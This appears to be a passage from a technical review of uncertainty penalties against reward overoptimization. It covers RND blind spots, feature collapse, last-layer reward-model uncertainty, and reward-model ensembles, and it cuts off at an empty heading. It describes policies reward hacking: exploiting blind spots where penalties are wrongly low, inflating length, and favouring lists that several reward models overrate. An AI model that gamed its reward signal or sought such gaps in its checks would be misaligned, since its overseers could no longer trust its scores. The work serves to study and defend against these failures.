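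In *Mitigating Overgeneralization in RND via Spectral Target Design*, Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained standard RND on points arranged in a ring to study how it extrapolates. Points in the empty middle were far from all the data, yet their scores overlapped with those of points on the ring. This blind spot appeared without any policy searching for it.

Their explanation assumes very wide networks and splits the target's outputs into patterns, some of which the predictor learns easily and some with difficulty. In their analysis, the error that remains in a pattern is proportional to

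(c / (e + c))² × q

where e measures how easily the predictor learns the pattern, q is how much the target varies along it, and c is a small constant that limits how closely the predictor fits. With c = 1, an easy pattern with e = 99 and q = 10 leaves an error of 0.001. A hard pattern with e = 0.25 leaves 0.064 if q is 0.1, and 0.64 if q is 1. The score is therefore useful only if the target varies along patterns that the predictor finds hard. In standard RND, both networks usually have the same architecture, so the target tends to vary along patterns that the predictor finds easy and can extrapolate. This differs from feature collapse, in which a network maps new inputs onto the same features as familiar ones.

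Jeong and colleagues replace the random network with random cosine waves and add a setting for how quickly the waves change. Faster waves are harder to extrapolate, so the score rises sooner outside the data. If the waves are too fast, irrelevant noise in the input also raises the score.

| Method | Average, 18 running datasets | Average, 6 AntMaze datasets |
|---|---|---|
| SAC-RND, as first published | 85.2 | 76.6 |
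| SAC-RND, later figures | 82.5 | 61.0 |
| SAC-DRND | 85.9 | 76.0 |
| SAC with cosine-wave target | 87.8 | 76.6 |

The two newer methods score much higher than the later SAC-RND results, which come from ten random seeds instead of four. But compared with the results Nikulin and colleagues first published, DRND is 0.7 points ahead on the running tasks and 0.6 behind on AntMaze, and the cosine-wave version is 2.6 points ahead on the running tasks and level on AntMaze. Jeong and colleagues also tuned the wave setting and λ for each dataset, so these averages are weak evidence that fixing the score's blind spots improved the policies.

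### Random test actions and optimized ones

Rezaeifar and Nikulin reached different conclusions from tests that did not select actions by their penalty scores. Suppose the penalty is wrongly low for one in 10,000 possible actions. A plot of the scores of a million random actions would include about 100 of these, too few to notice. Adding noise to recorded actions would reveal them only if they lie near the data. But a policy can follow the gradient to these actions and keep choosing them if the Q-function overestimates their value.

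The experiment without a Q-function comes closer to testing the score under optimization, because it trained the policy to minimize that score. With FiLM, the policy ended up near the recorded actions rather than in a blind spot. However, nothing in that experiment drew the policy toward overrated actions. The full method trains the policy to choose actions with both a low penalty and a high estimated value, which can lead it to a blind spot that it would never reach by minimizing the penalty alone.

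A falling penalty during training does not show that a policy is avoiding unfamiliar actions, because the penalty would also fall if the policy were exploiting a blind spot. Rezaeifar and colleagues saw the average penalty of their reconstruction-based method fall smoothly during training and concluded that the policy was avoiding unfamiliar actions. Their policies' returns support this conclusion, but only indirectly. The high D4RL scores of SAC-RND and its successors likewise suggest that the policies rarely found large blind spots, at least at the values of λ chosen by tuning on real returns.

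A more direct test would replay the trained policy's actions in the physics simulator, as Lu and colleagues did for learned simulators, and compare the resulting return with the Q-function's estimate. If large overestimates occur where the RND score is low, the policy has found blind spots. Jeong and colleagues test separation on toy data and judge their trained policies by their returns, so they do not make this comparison. Refitting the predictor on the policy's own actions would not fix a blind spot, because the predictor would learn to match the target there and the penalty would shrink further.

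## Feature collapse: when a network cannot tell new inputs from old ones

Random network distillation compares raw inputs with the dataset. Many other uncertainty scores pass the input through a prediction network and measure how far its features lie from those of the training data. Features are the numbers that a network computes internally, usually in the last layer before its output. They often reflect similarity better than raw inputs do, since shifting a photograph by a few pixels greatly changes its pixel values but not what it shows. However, features contain only the information that training has kept. In feature collapse, the network maps an unfamiliar input onto the features of a familiar one, so the distance between them is close to zero, and so is any penalty based on it.

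### Why training merges inputs

A network trained only to predict a label gains nothing from keeping information that the label does not depend on. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (Postels, Segu et al., 2022) adds that discarding information can even improve accuracy on the training data, because the network can rely on a shortcut that happens to work there. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (Jimenez and Katzfuss, 2025) illustrates feature collapse with a network that has learned to tell cats from dogs and then receives a picture of a mouse. The middle layers represent the mouse differently from the cats, but by the last feature layer the difference has almost vanished, and the network confidently labels the mouse a cat.

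van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, show the same effect on a plane. They trained a network to separate two clusters of points, then passed a grid of unrelated points through it. The network squeezed the whole plane onto a single line. One marked point that had started well away from both clusters landed on top of the training data.

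Their explanation concerns deep kernel learning, in which a network computes features and a Gaussian process makes predictions from them. A Gaussian process predicts from similarity to training examples and becomes uncertain far from all of them, so it should estimate uncertainty well. But its training objective contains a complexity penalty, the logarithm of the determinant of a matrix of similarities between the training points' features. For two points with a similarity of k and a noise level of 0.1, the determinant is 1.1² − k². The penalty is log 1.21 = 0.19 if the features are far apart (k = 0) and log 0.21 = −1.56 if they are identical (k = 1). Training lowers this penalty, so it pulls together the features of any points that the predictions do not need to keep apart. The penalty is not calculated from unfamiliar points, but a network that pulls the training points together tends to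 compress the space around them too.

Standard tests miss the problem. Test examples usually resemble the training data, so a collapsed network can predict them accurately and report sensible confidence.

### A limit on how much distances can change

The usual remedy is a two-sided Lipschitz condition, which ties distances between features to distances between inputs. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, write it for a feature extractor f as

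K_L d(x₁, x₂) ≤ ‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖ ≤ K_U d(x₁, x₂)

for all inputs x₁ and x₂, where d is a distance between inputs and K_L and K_U are positive constants. The left side prevents collapse. If K_L is 0.5, two inputs that are 10 apart must have features at least 5 apart. The right side keeps small changes in the input from causing large jumps in the features, which would hurt predictions on new examples.

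Researchers have tried several ways to impose the condition. DUQ, a 2020 method from the same Oxford group, penalizes the network when its features change too slowly or too quickly with the input, but the penalty is slow to compute and hard to tune. Reversible networks cannot lose information until their final stage, but they need much more memory. The most common choice combines residual layers with spectral normalization. A residual layer outputs x + g(x), its input plus a learned change, so it erases a difference between two inputs only if the learned change cancels that difference. Spectral normalization limits the learned change by capping how much each weight matrix can stretch its input.

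If g stretches distances by at most a factor c, two inputs that enter the layer a distance d apart come out between (1 − c)d and (1 + c)d apart. With c = 0.5, ten layers can still shrink a distance by a factor of about 1,000 or stretch it by a factor of 58. Once c reaches 1, the lower limit is no longer positive. van Amersfoort and colleagues capped c at 3, the lowest value that did not noticeably reduce accuracy, so this argument does not rule out collapse in their network. The steps that shrink an image inside the network can also violate the condition. The researchers acknowledge that their method, DUE, does not guarantee correct uncertainty, and the evidence for it is mainly experimental.

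### How well the remedy works on images

A standard test trains a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, and checks whether it is more uncertain about photographs of house numbers. The score is the probability that a random house number gets a higher uncertainty than a random CIFAR-10 image, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Van Amersfoort and colleagues tested two earlier forms of deep kernel learning, SV-DKL and GPDNN, with and without the remedy. DUE is essentially GPDNN with the remedy.

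| Method | Network | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Detection of house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SV-DKL, no remedy | VGG-19 | 93.6% | 0.498 |
| SV-DKL with remedy | Wide ResNet | 95.7% | 0.959 |
| GPDNN, no remedy | VGG-19 | 93.7% | 0.876 |
| DUE | Wide ResNet | 95.6% | 0.958 |
| Ordinary classifier | Wide ResNet | 96.2% | 0.932 |
| Ensemble of five classifiers | Wide ResNet | 96.6% | 0.967 |

Without the remedy, SV-DKL classified over 93% of images correctly, yet its uncertainty was no better than chance at detecting house numbers. The gain from the remedy is hard to judge because the networks also changed. VGG-19 has no residual layers and differs in other ways too. An ordinary Wide ResNet classifier without spectral normalization already scored 0.932, so much of the improvement may come from the network rather than the normalization.

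Mukhoti and colleagues used a simpler score. After training, they fitted one normal distribution to the features of each class and treated an input as uncertain if its features had a low density under these distributions. They tested it on handwritten digits, some deliberately ambiguous, with pictures of clothing as the unfamiliar inputs. The densities for digits and clothing overlapped in two networks without residual layers but separated in a residual network with spectral normalization. This comparison also changes the architecture and the normalization together. On the house-number test, their method reached 0.979, compared with 0.944 for an ordinary classifier's uncertainty and 0.977 for an ensemble of five.

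A method can detect unfamiliar inputs without its uncertainty tracking the model's errors, so Postels and colleagues also measured calibration on corrupted images and driving scenes. Calibration here means how closely the uncertainty follows the model's performance as inputs gradually become less like the training data. Methods based on regularized features detected unfamiliar inputs well, but many were poorly calibrated. Some ways of regularizing the features were also only weakly related to either detection or calibration.

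Postels and colleagues raise a further difficulty with the distance d. Spectral normalization in effect uses the straight-line distance between inputs, which may not reflect the differences that matter. A robot's state mixes angles with speeds, so the distance depends on the units. For written answers, it is unclear how to define the distance between two inputs.

Jimenez and Katzfuss avoid retraining the network by looking for an earlier layer where collapse has not yet happened. They skip layers where 0.2 or less of the features' variance lies within classes. From the rest, they choose the layer that classifies best when each input is assigned to the nearest class average, and then fit an uncertainty model to that layer's features. They report that this matches or exceeds methods that retrain the network, and that it brings VGG-16 up to the level of a residual network with spectral normalization.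 Their selection rule is only an indirect check for feature collapse, because it measures neural collapse, in which examples of one class converge on the same features. A layer could keep cats apart from each other and still map a mouse to the same features as one of the cats.

### A policy with two directions to move in

These experiments use a fixed set of unfamiliar images, but a policy chooses its own inputs. Whether feature collapse causes harm in that case depends on where the reward estimate comes from.

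Suppose each input has two coordinates, x₁ and x₂. In the data, x₁ ranges from −1 to 1 and x₂ is always 0. The true reward is x₁ − |x₂|, but because x₂ never varies in the data, the network learns x₁ as its only feature. The penalty is λ times the distance from an input's feature to the nearest recorded feature. The recorded input A = (0.8, 0) and the new input B = (0.8, 5) both have the feature 0.8 and a penalty of zero, but their true rewards are 0.8 and −4.2.

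If the reward estimate uses the same feature, both inputs get an estimate of 0.8, so nothing learned favors either one. Some algorithms, such as soft actor-critic, also reward varied actions. With these, the policy would spread along x₂ because doing so doesn't appear to reduce reward. A KL penalty toward a reference policy that keeps x₂ near 0 would counteract this.

Suppose a different model supplies the reward and extrapolates as x₁ + 0.5x₂, which fits the data just as well. B now scores 3.3, A still scores 0.8, and (0.8, 50) scores 25.8. The penalty is zero at all three points for any λ, so the policy keeps moving along x₂ while its true reward falls. This can happen whenever a simulator or reward model supplies the reward and a different network supplies the features for the penalty.

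A two-sided Lipschitz condition with K_L = 0.5 would help here. B is at least 5 away from every recorded input, so its feature must be at least 2.5 away from every recorded feature. With λ = 1, the penalty cancels the false gain of 2.5, and a larger λ makes B worse than A.

Collapse can also mix directions instead of dropping one. Since x₂ is always 0 in the data, the network could learn x₁ + x₂ as both its feature and its reward estimate. The input (−4, 5) then has the feature 1, the same as the best recorded input, although its true reward is −9. A policy that starts at (0, 0) and follows the gradient raises both coordinates equally and reaches the feature 1 at (0.5, 0.5), where the true reward is 0, compared with 1 at (1, 0). The penalty begins only when the feature exceeds 1. Using the same features for the reward and the penalty therefore limits how far the estimated reward can rise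 above familiar values without a penalty, but the policy can still reach a familiar value at an input whose true reward is lower.

### The last layer of a reward model

Penalties computed from a reward model's own features belong to this shared-feature case. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, use the features e that the reward model's last layer computes for a prompt and an answer. The model's reward is φ·e, where φ is a vector of final weights. Their uncertainty is

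U = b √(eᵀM⁻¹e), with M = cI + Σ eᵢeᵢᵀ

where the sum runs over all answers in the preference data, I is the identity matrix, c is a small constant and b sets the scale. The matrix M records how much data the model has seen in each direction of the feature space.

Suppose b = c = 1 and the network computes two features, which are (1, 0) or (−1, 0) for each of 10,000 training answers. A new answer with features (1, 0) gets U = 0.01, and one with (10, 0) gets 0.1. An answer with (0, 1) gets 1, because the training data contain nothing in that direction. But a completely new kind of answer also gets 0.01 if the network maps it to (1, 0).

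The score shrinks as data accumulate, even for extreme features. With a million training answers of the same kind, (10, 0) would also get only 0.01. van Amersfoort and colleagues show a similar effect in SNGP, an image-classification method that also approximates a Gaussian process with a fixed number of features. Its uncertainty in a region without data was wide after 1,000 training points and had almost vanished after a million.

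The score needs only one reward model, while ensemble disagreement requires several. It is based on a theorem about infinitely wide networks, which bounds the gap between true and estimated reward by U plus a constant. U covers errors in the final weights φ, and the constant is an upper bound on errors in the features. Zhang and colleagues drop the constant because it is the same for every answer, but the actual feature error can differ between answers. Feature collapse is an error of this kind.

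One argument for focusing on the final weights, φ, is that only the preference data determine them, while the language model has already learned general features from a huge amount of text. It is reasonable to expect milder collapse than in a small classifier trained from scratch. But training a reward model usually adjusts the whole network, so some of those general features may still disappear.

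To test the score, Zhang and colleagues used a reward model based on a 13-billion-parameter language model in place of human judgment. They trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on its labels, then used the smaller model to train a policy with PPO and no KL penalty. As the policy trained, the smaller model's rewards rose above the larger model's, and U rose along with the gap. They did not train the policy against U.

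The paper's own training method, AdvPO, does train against the uncertainty. It searches the plausible final weights around the learned φ for the ones that most reduce the policy's average reward relative to some reference answers, then trains the policy with those weights. Because it uses the policy's average features, it is less cautious than a penalty on each answer. If half the answers deviate in one direction and half in the opposite direction, the deviations cancel in the average, and so do the errors a linear reward makes on them.

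With AdvPO, the larger model's reward stayed high and U stayed stable, whereas with PPO the larger model's reward fell. The larger model's reward does not depend on the smaller model's features, so this suggests that the AdvPO policy had not found a large blind spot within the 1,500 training steps.

In a separate experiment with real human preferences, Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4 to compare answers from different policies, and human judges decided the cases where GPT-4 was inconsistent or found a tie. The table shows how often each method's summaries of online posts beat or lost to those of plain PPO on 100 prompts.

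| Method | Wins | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with U subtracted from each answer's reward | 50% | 30% |
| AdvPO | 75% | 18% |

The reference answers account for much of AdvPO's lead. Against a version of PPO that also used them, AdvPO won 55% of comparisons and lost 39%. In this experiment, Zhang and colleagues selected AdvPO policies that had high validation reward and no continuous rise in uncertainty. A policy in a collapsed region could meet both criteria.

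### Exploited answers as outliers

InfoRM, the reward model in Miao, Ding and colleagues' *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), is trained to keep features that predict human preferences and discard other information about the answer, such as its length. A two-sided Lipschitz condition requires a network to preserve differences between inputs whether or not they affect the prediction, so the two approaches conflict.

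They then measure how far an answer's features s lie from those of the language model before reinforcement learning:

D = √((s − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(s − μ))

Here μ is the average of the original model's features and Σ is their covariance matrix, which describes how much they vary in each direction. D is the Mahalanobis distance. If the features normally vary by 0.1 in one direction and by 2 in another, a shift of 1 counts as 10 in the narrow direction and 0.5 in the wide one. Training subtracts a multiple of D from the reward.

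GPT-4 labelled the trained policies' answers as exploiting the reward if they were overly cautious, off-target, or wordy and repetitive. Across four language models and fifteen datasets, the exploiting answers were outliers, with much larger distances than normal answers. Straight-line distance and the angle between features did not separate the two groups. Adding the distance penalty to InfoRM helped most on prompts that test harmlessness. With Llama 2 7B, GPT-4 preferred the penalized policy's answers in 39% of comparisons and the unpenalized policy's in 16%. On prompts that test helpfulness, the figures were 28% and 24%. A KL penalty lost 57% of helpfulness comparisons to the distance penalty and won 13%, but it came close on harmlessness.

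Exploited answers might stand out even after compression because, if the reward is linear in the features, a policy can't reach an extreme score with ordinary features. In that case, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that an answer scoring k standard deviations above the original model's average must have a distance D of at least k. The same holds for excellent answers, so the penalty lowers their scores too. In this linear case, a penalty weight is also either too strong or too weak. If it exceeds the standard deviation of the reward, no move away from the average answer raises the penalized reward, but if it is smaller, moving further in the best direction always does, and only the limits on what the policy can write stop it. InfoRM's reward is not linear in its features, though Miao and colleagues assume linearity and a fixed feature extractor when they prove that their penalty amounts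 to pessimism.

The outlier pattern did not appear reliably in the features of an ordinary reward model, where some outliers were normal answers. This seems to conflict with Zhang and colleagues' success with ordinary last-layer features, but the tests differed. Zhang and colleagues compared uncertainty with the gap between two reward models during training, while Miao and colleagues looked at individual answers that GPT-4 had labelled.

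Miao and colleagues also propose monitoring the share of answers whose distance is improbably large, and stopping training when it rises. This works as a warning when the policy trains only on the reward, but not when it also trains to reduce the distance. Their GPT-4 labels are a better check, and they also show fewer exploiting answers with the penalty. However, the labels cover only the kinds of exploitation described in GPT-4's instructions.

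### Do policies seek out collapsed regions?

None of these six studies shows a policy moving into a collapsed region during training. The image experiments show that such regions exist in some networks, and in the worst case they were so large that a random unfamiliar image would usually fall in one. The claim that a policy would move into them is an inference from the argument that optimization selects for errors in the penalty. The closest test, AdvPO's comparison with the larger reward model, found no sign of this.

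An experiment could settle the question by training a policy with a penalty based on feature distance, then collecting the answers that get a low penalty and a high estimated reward but a poor rating from an independent judge. If the reward model's features for these answers match its features for good familiar answers, while a different network's features distinguish the two groups, the policy has reached a collapsed region. Repeating the training with the reward and the penalty computed from separate features would test the worse case in the two-direction example, where the reward itself drives the policy into such a region.

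## Reward-model ensembles in language-model training

AdvPO and InfoRM estimate uncertainty from the features of one reward model. A more common approach trains several reward models on the same preference data and estimates uncertainty from the spread of their scores, much as MOPO's variants use the spread among simulators. Two studies report that this largely removed the harm from optimizing too hard. A third found that policies still exploited errors that all the reward models shared.

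### Measuring overoptimization

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model against a reward model that was itself trained on people's choices. If the reward model scores two answers r₁ and r₂, the predicted chance that people prefer the first is 1/(1 + e^(r₂ − r₁)). A 1-point lead gives a 73% chance, and a 2-point lead gives 88%. Overoptimization begins when the real quality of the policy's answers starts to fall while their scores keep rising.

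Having people rate every answer would cost too much, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced them with a large "gold" reward model in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. The gold model labels pairs of answers, smaller proxy reward models train on those labels, and a policy trains against a proxy. In this setup, the gold score is the true quality by definition. It typically rises and then falls as the policy trains.

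They optimized in two ways. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers from the policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Its KL divergence from the original policy is about log n − (n − 1)/n, or 3.2 nats for 64 answers. Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself and can move it much further. For reinforcement learning, the gain in gold score follows

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β depend on the size of the proxy and its training data. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1). The gain is back to zero at e times that distance. With α = 0.9 and β = 0.3, for example, the gain peaks at 2.2 when the KL divergence is about 55 nats, falls to 1.5 at 200 nats and disappears at about 403.

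Gao and colleagues also tested a KL penalty, which limited how far the policy moved. At a given KL divergence, the penalty let the policy reach a higher proxy score but did not measurably improve the gold score. Larger policies gained less from optimization than smaller ones and overoptimized about as much. Larger proxy reward models and more preference data reduced overoptimization.

The same curve describes direct preference optimization (DPO) and similar methods, which train the policy on preference pairs without an explicit reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's comparisons in place of a gold score and found that the formula above had half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length did not stop the decline and may have made it worse. The September 2026 preprint *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward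 Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias) proposes a new law and tests it with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. It reports that the law explains 97% to 99% of the variation in performance.

### Three ways to combine the scores

Suppose k reward models give an answer the scores R₁ to R_k. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compare three rules for turning them into one reward:

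- the mean of the scores
- the lowest score
- the mean minus λ times the variance, where the variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean

The table applies the rules to three invented answers, with five reward models and λ = 0.5.

| Answer | Five scores | True quality | Mean | Lowest | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2, 2, 2, 7 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
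| B | 2.5 from every model | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| C | 6 from every model | 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

If the policy can write only A or B, the mean favours A because one model badly overrates it, while the other two rules favour B. The lowest score does not overrate an answer as long as at least one model does not, and it needs no λ. If the policy can also write C, all three rules favour C, the worst answer.

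The rules also work only if scores are comparable across models. Preference training uses only differences between two answers to the same prompt, so a model can add any constant to all its scores for that prompt without changing its predictions. If one model adds 5 and another subtracts 5, the lowest score nearly always comes from the second. To fix this, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, add a small training term that pulls the sum of each pair's scores toward zero.

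### Results with simulated labels

Coste and colleagues used the gold-model setup with openly available models. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, the gold model 7 billion, and the proxies 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion. Each ensemble usually contained five proxies, all trained from the same pretrained language model on the same labels. The proxies differed only in the random initial weights of the scoring layer and the order of the training examples. In some experiments, the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels, because human raters disagree at about that rate.

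The best-of-n experiments used up to 12,500 answers per prompt, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 8.4 nats from the initial policy. Optimizing the ensemble's lowest score, or its mean score minus a variance penalty, did not lead to overoptimization. Optimizing the mean alone did, but only when some training labels were flipped. Compared with single reward models, ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30% with clean labels and by up to about 75% with flipped ones.

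In PPO training, using the ensemble's lowest score or a variance penalty reduced overoptimization, but neither eliminated it on its own. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably reducing quality. A single reward model needed a KL weight of 0.2, which constrained the policy so much that its final quality suffered.

With flipped labels, the variance among the five scores grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on the mean, but only about 20% when it trained with the variance penalty. Low variance alone could mean that the policy had found outputs the models agreed on but scored wrongly. Here the gold score was also better, so the policy was more likely producing outputs the models scored reliably. Most reasonable values of λ worked, and five ensemble members did little better than four.

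*Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA) to reduce the number of parameters an ensemble needs. LoRA freezes a pretrained network and learns a small correction to its weights, expressed as the product of two narrow matrices. Five reward models can then share one large network and differ only in their corrections. The corrections amounted to 4.5% of the parameters of a small reward model and 1.25% of those of a 7-billion-parameter one.

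Corrections to the same network tend to be too similar. Zhai and colleagues stack one matrix from each correction into a larger matrix and add a training term meant to increase its rank, the number of independent directions it contains. Five corrections of rank 8 give a stack of rank 8 if they are identical and rank 40 if they are fully independent. Without this term, the spread of scores rose quickly and then failed to separate good answers from overoptimized ones, whereas with it the spread grew gradually as the policy moved away from its starting point.

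They subtracted a multiple of the standard deviation from the reward and tested the result on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit post summaries, relabelled by a 6-billion-parameter gold model. Training on the ensemble's mean still caused clear overoptimization, even with the more diverse corrections. The penalty removed it across four random seeds. With the penalty, the final proxy score was lower and the final gold score was higher, as one would expect if the penalty had blocked answers that scored well only on the proxy.

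Their method also beat ordinary RLHF in a test on human preferences for a helpful assistant, as scored by another reward model. But the RLHF baseline used a single, fully fine-tuned reward model, so this comparison does not separate the effect of the penalty from that of the ensemble.

Zhai and colleagues also explain how a KL penalty can fail to penalize a bad answer. For a single answer, the penalty is β times the logarithm of the answer's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the original model. If the original model writes a poor answer once in 100,000 attempts and the policy writes it once in a million, the logarithm is −2.3, so the KL term raises the reward by 2.3β. This adds to the reward model's error on that answer, even though the penalty's average over the policy's answers is never negative.

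### Results with human labels

Eisenstein and colleagues trained reward models on human preferences and tested whether using different random seeds made the models' errors independent. They pretrained the T5 language model from scratch with five seeds at each of three sizes, 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times for each task, giving 25 reward models per task and size. A pretraining ensemble combines five models with different pretraining seeds, while a fine-tuning ensemble, the kind Coste and colleagues used, combines five that share a pretrained model.

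The 25 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test pairs, but their scores diverged on answers that one of them had selected. The 3-billion-parameter versions averaged 71.4% accuracy on TL;DR, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. When a 3-billion-parameter model picked the best of 64 summaries, its own average score rose from 0.67 to 2.88. Models with the same pretraining rated the chosen summaries 2.63, and models with different pretraining rated them 2.35. The apparent gain was therefore about 11% smaller under models with the same pretraining and 24% smaller under models with different pretraining. Scores from models with the same pretraining revealed less than half of the overestimate that scores from models with different pretraining revealed.

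The next table shows how often the best of 64 summaries beat an unselected summary, again with 3-billion-parameter models. The summary chosen by a single reward model won 85.3% of the time.

| Ensemble | Mean | Mean minus standard deviation | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 87.3% | 87.2% | 86.8% |
| Pretraining | 90.0% | 89.5% | 88.3% |

A larger reward model trained on the same preference data, not people, scored the results. Different pretraining improved these scores more than any choice of rule, and the cautious rules scored slightly lower than taking the mean. With smaller reward models on the same task, the cautious rules scored slightly higher than the mean.

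Reinforcement learning moved the policies much further than best-of-64 sampling. The next table gives the judge's scores for policies that Eisenstein and colleagues trained as helpful assistants with the smallest reward models. A smaller KL weight lets the policy move further.

| Reward during training | KL weight 0.1 | KL weight 0.05 | KL weight 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 1.43 | 1.03 | −0.35 |
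| Fine-tuning ensemble, mean | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.04 |
| Fine-tuning ensemble, mean minus standard deviation | 1.43 | 1.59 | 0.24 |
| Pretraining ensemble, mean | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.22 |
| Pretraining ensemble, mean minus standard deviation | 1.34 | 1.70 | 0.64 |

Every method, including the two that subtract the disagreement, did worse at the lowest KL weight than at the middle one. Subtracting the disagreement helped the fine-tuning ensemble a little but hurt the pretraining ensemble. With 3-billion-parameter reward models, the ensembles' scores were still rising at the lowest KL weight tested, and only the single model's score had begun to fall.

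These scores may be too high, because the judge could make the same errors as the smaller reward models. Eisenstein and colleagues repeated part of the evaluation with PaLM 2, a language model that had not been trained on the preference data, and found more cases where further training lowered the win rate.

The ensembles also encouraged specific habits. In the helpfulness data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists. After reinforcement learning, roughly half the answers were lists, both with the pretraining ensemble and with three of its five members used alone. On TL;DR, the ensemble doubled the length of summaries and of the longest passage copied from the original post. When the reward model measured factual accuracy instead, summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers.

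A list is not necessarily a bad answer, but lists were equally common among preferred and rejected answers, so their frequency did not justify a higher reward. Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that the members extrapolated in the same wrong way far from their training data, so the ensemble was as vulnerable as any one of them. Answer C in the first table shows the same situation.

### Why the studies disagree

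One difference is the kind of label. In Coste and colleagues' study and in Zhai and colleagues' TL;DR test, a gold model both supplied the labels and scored the results, so a bias it shared with its proxies, such as overrating lists, did not count as an error. The flipped labels were also chosen at random, and random mistakes tend to differ between models and cancel in an average. People make systematic mistakes too, which every model trained on their choices can learn.

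The policies also moved different distances from their starting points. Eisenstein and colleagues trained for 20,000 steps at each KL weight, roughly until the policy stopped improving, while Coste and colleagues trained for 3,000 steps in most experiments. Eisenstein and colleagues note that a policy stopped partway may not have found the highest reward available at its KL divergence. A shorter run can therefore fail to reveal errors that the policy would exploit with more training.

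The two groups' results agree more than their summaries do. Both groups found that ensembles outperformed single models, that best-of-n sampling was fairly safe, and that strong reinforcement learning could still overoptimize an ensemble when the KL penalty was weak or absent. Neither group ran the same ensemble on both simulated and human labels, so the size of each effect is unknown.

### Why a shared error causes no disagreement

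An August 2026 preprint, *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026), works out what the spread of scores can reveal. In its simplest case, reward model j gives an answer the score

r_j = q + c + u_j

where q is the answer's true quality, c is an error that all J models share, and u_j is the error of model j alone. The errors average zero and are independent of each other. The ensemble's mean score is q + c + ū, where ū is the average of the individual errors, so the variance of its error is

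v = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

Adding models shrinks the second term but leaves the first unchanged. To find the disagreement, subtract the mean score from each model's score:

r_j − (q + c + ū) = u_j − ū

Both q and c cancel. The expected disagreement, the average of these squared differences, is (J − 1)/J × Var(u), which does not depend on the shared error.

No formula can recover the shared error from the scores alone. If five models all score an answer 6, its true value may be 6, with no shared error, or 1, with a shared error of 5. Any calculation that uses only the scores gives the same result in both cases. Telling them apart requires outside evidence about quality or an extra assumption, such as that no answer of this kind can be worth more than 4.

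Afrin and Shihab then bound how much a search can gain from the remaining error. A generator proposes K answers, and the ensemble picks the one with the highest mean score. Let z_k be the error in the mean score of answer k, and assume its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance v. For any positive t, e^(t × max z) is at most the sum of e^(t z_k) over the K answers. Taking averages and then logarithms gives

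average of max z ≤ (log K)/t + tv/2

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 log K / v), where it equals √(2v log K). The picked answer is therefore overrated by at most this much on average. This leaves out any constant that a reward model adds to all answers to a prompt, which cannot change the choice. The picked answer has the highest q + z, so a better answer can exceed it in true quality by at most the difference between their errors. The average loss in quality is therefore at most twice the bound, 2√(2v log K).

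The table gives the bound on the overestimate for five reward models picking the best of 64 answers.

| Var(c), shared | Var(u), individual | Expected disagreement | Variance of the mean's error | Bound on overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.29 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 1.20 | 3.16 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 1.02 | 2.91 |

The models disagree by the same amount in the first two ensembles, but the second ensemble can overrate its choice by more than twice as much. The third looks the most trustworthy but is nearly as bad as the second. An unlimited number of models would lower the second bound only from 3.16 to 2.88.

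The bound grows slowly with the number of answers searched, rising by half between 64 and 12,500 answers. But it assumes the errors keep the same limited spread throughout the search, and Afrin and Shihab note that this assumption can fail when a policy trains against the scores. Reinforcement learning can move the policy toward answers where the shared error is larger, as with lists.

Measuring the error that reward models share requires an independent measure of quality. If a stronger judge stands in for true quality, its own mistakes appear in every reward model's estimated error and look like shared error. Two judges with independent mistakes would solve this, because their mistakes cancel when one multiplies the two sets of estimated errors and averages the products. Independent judges are hard to find, though. Afrin and Shihab's two judges had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics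 problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

Their tests on real models were small. Five reward models picked among 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. Picking by the mean score gave a correct answer on 10.0% of problems. Picking by the lowest of the five scores or with the uncertainty penalty gave 10.8%, a difference of one problem. The best single model reached 7.5%, and a perfect judge would have reached about 37%. The generator solved only about 3% of problems per attempt, so there were few correct answers to find. In a separate test, four reward models from three model families reduced the error variance only as much as about 1.5 independent models would. A version of the bound that uses measured variances was too loose to be informative with the 80 problems available.

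### Conservative training before online training

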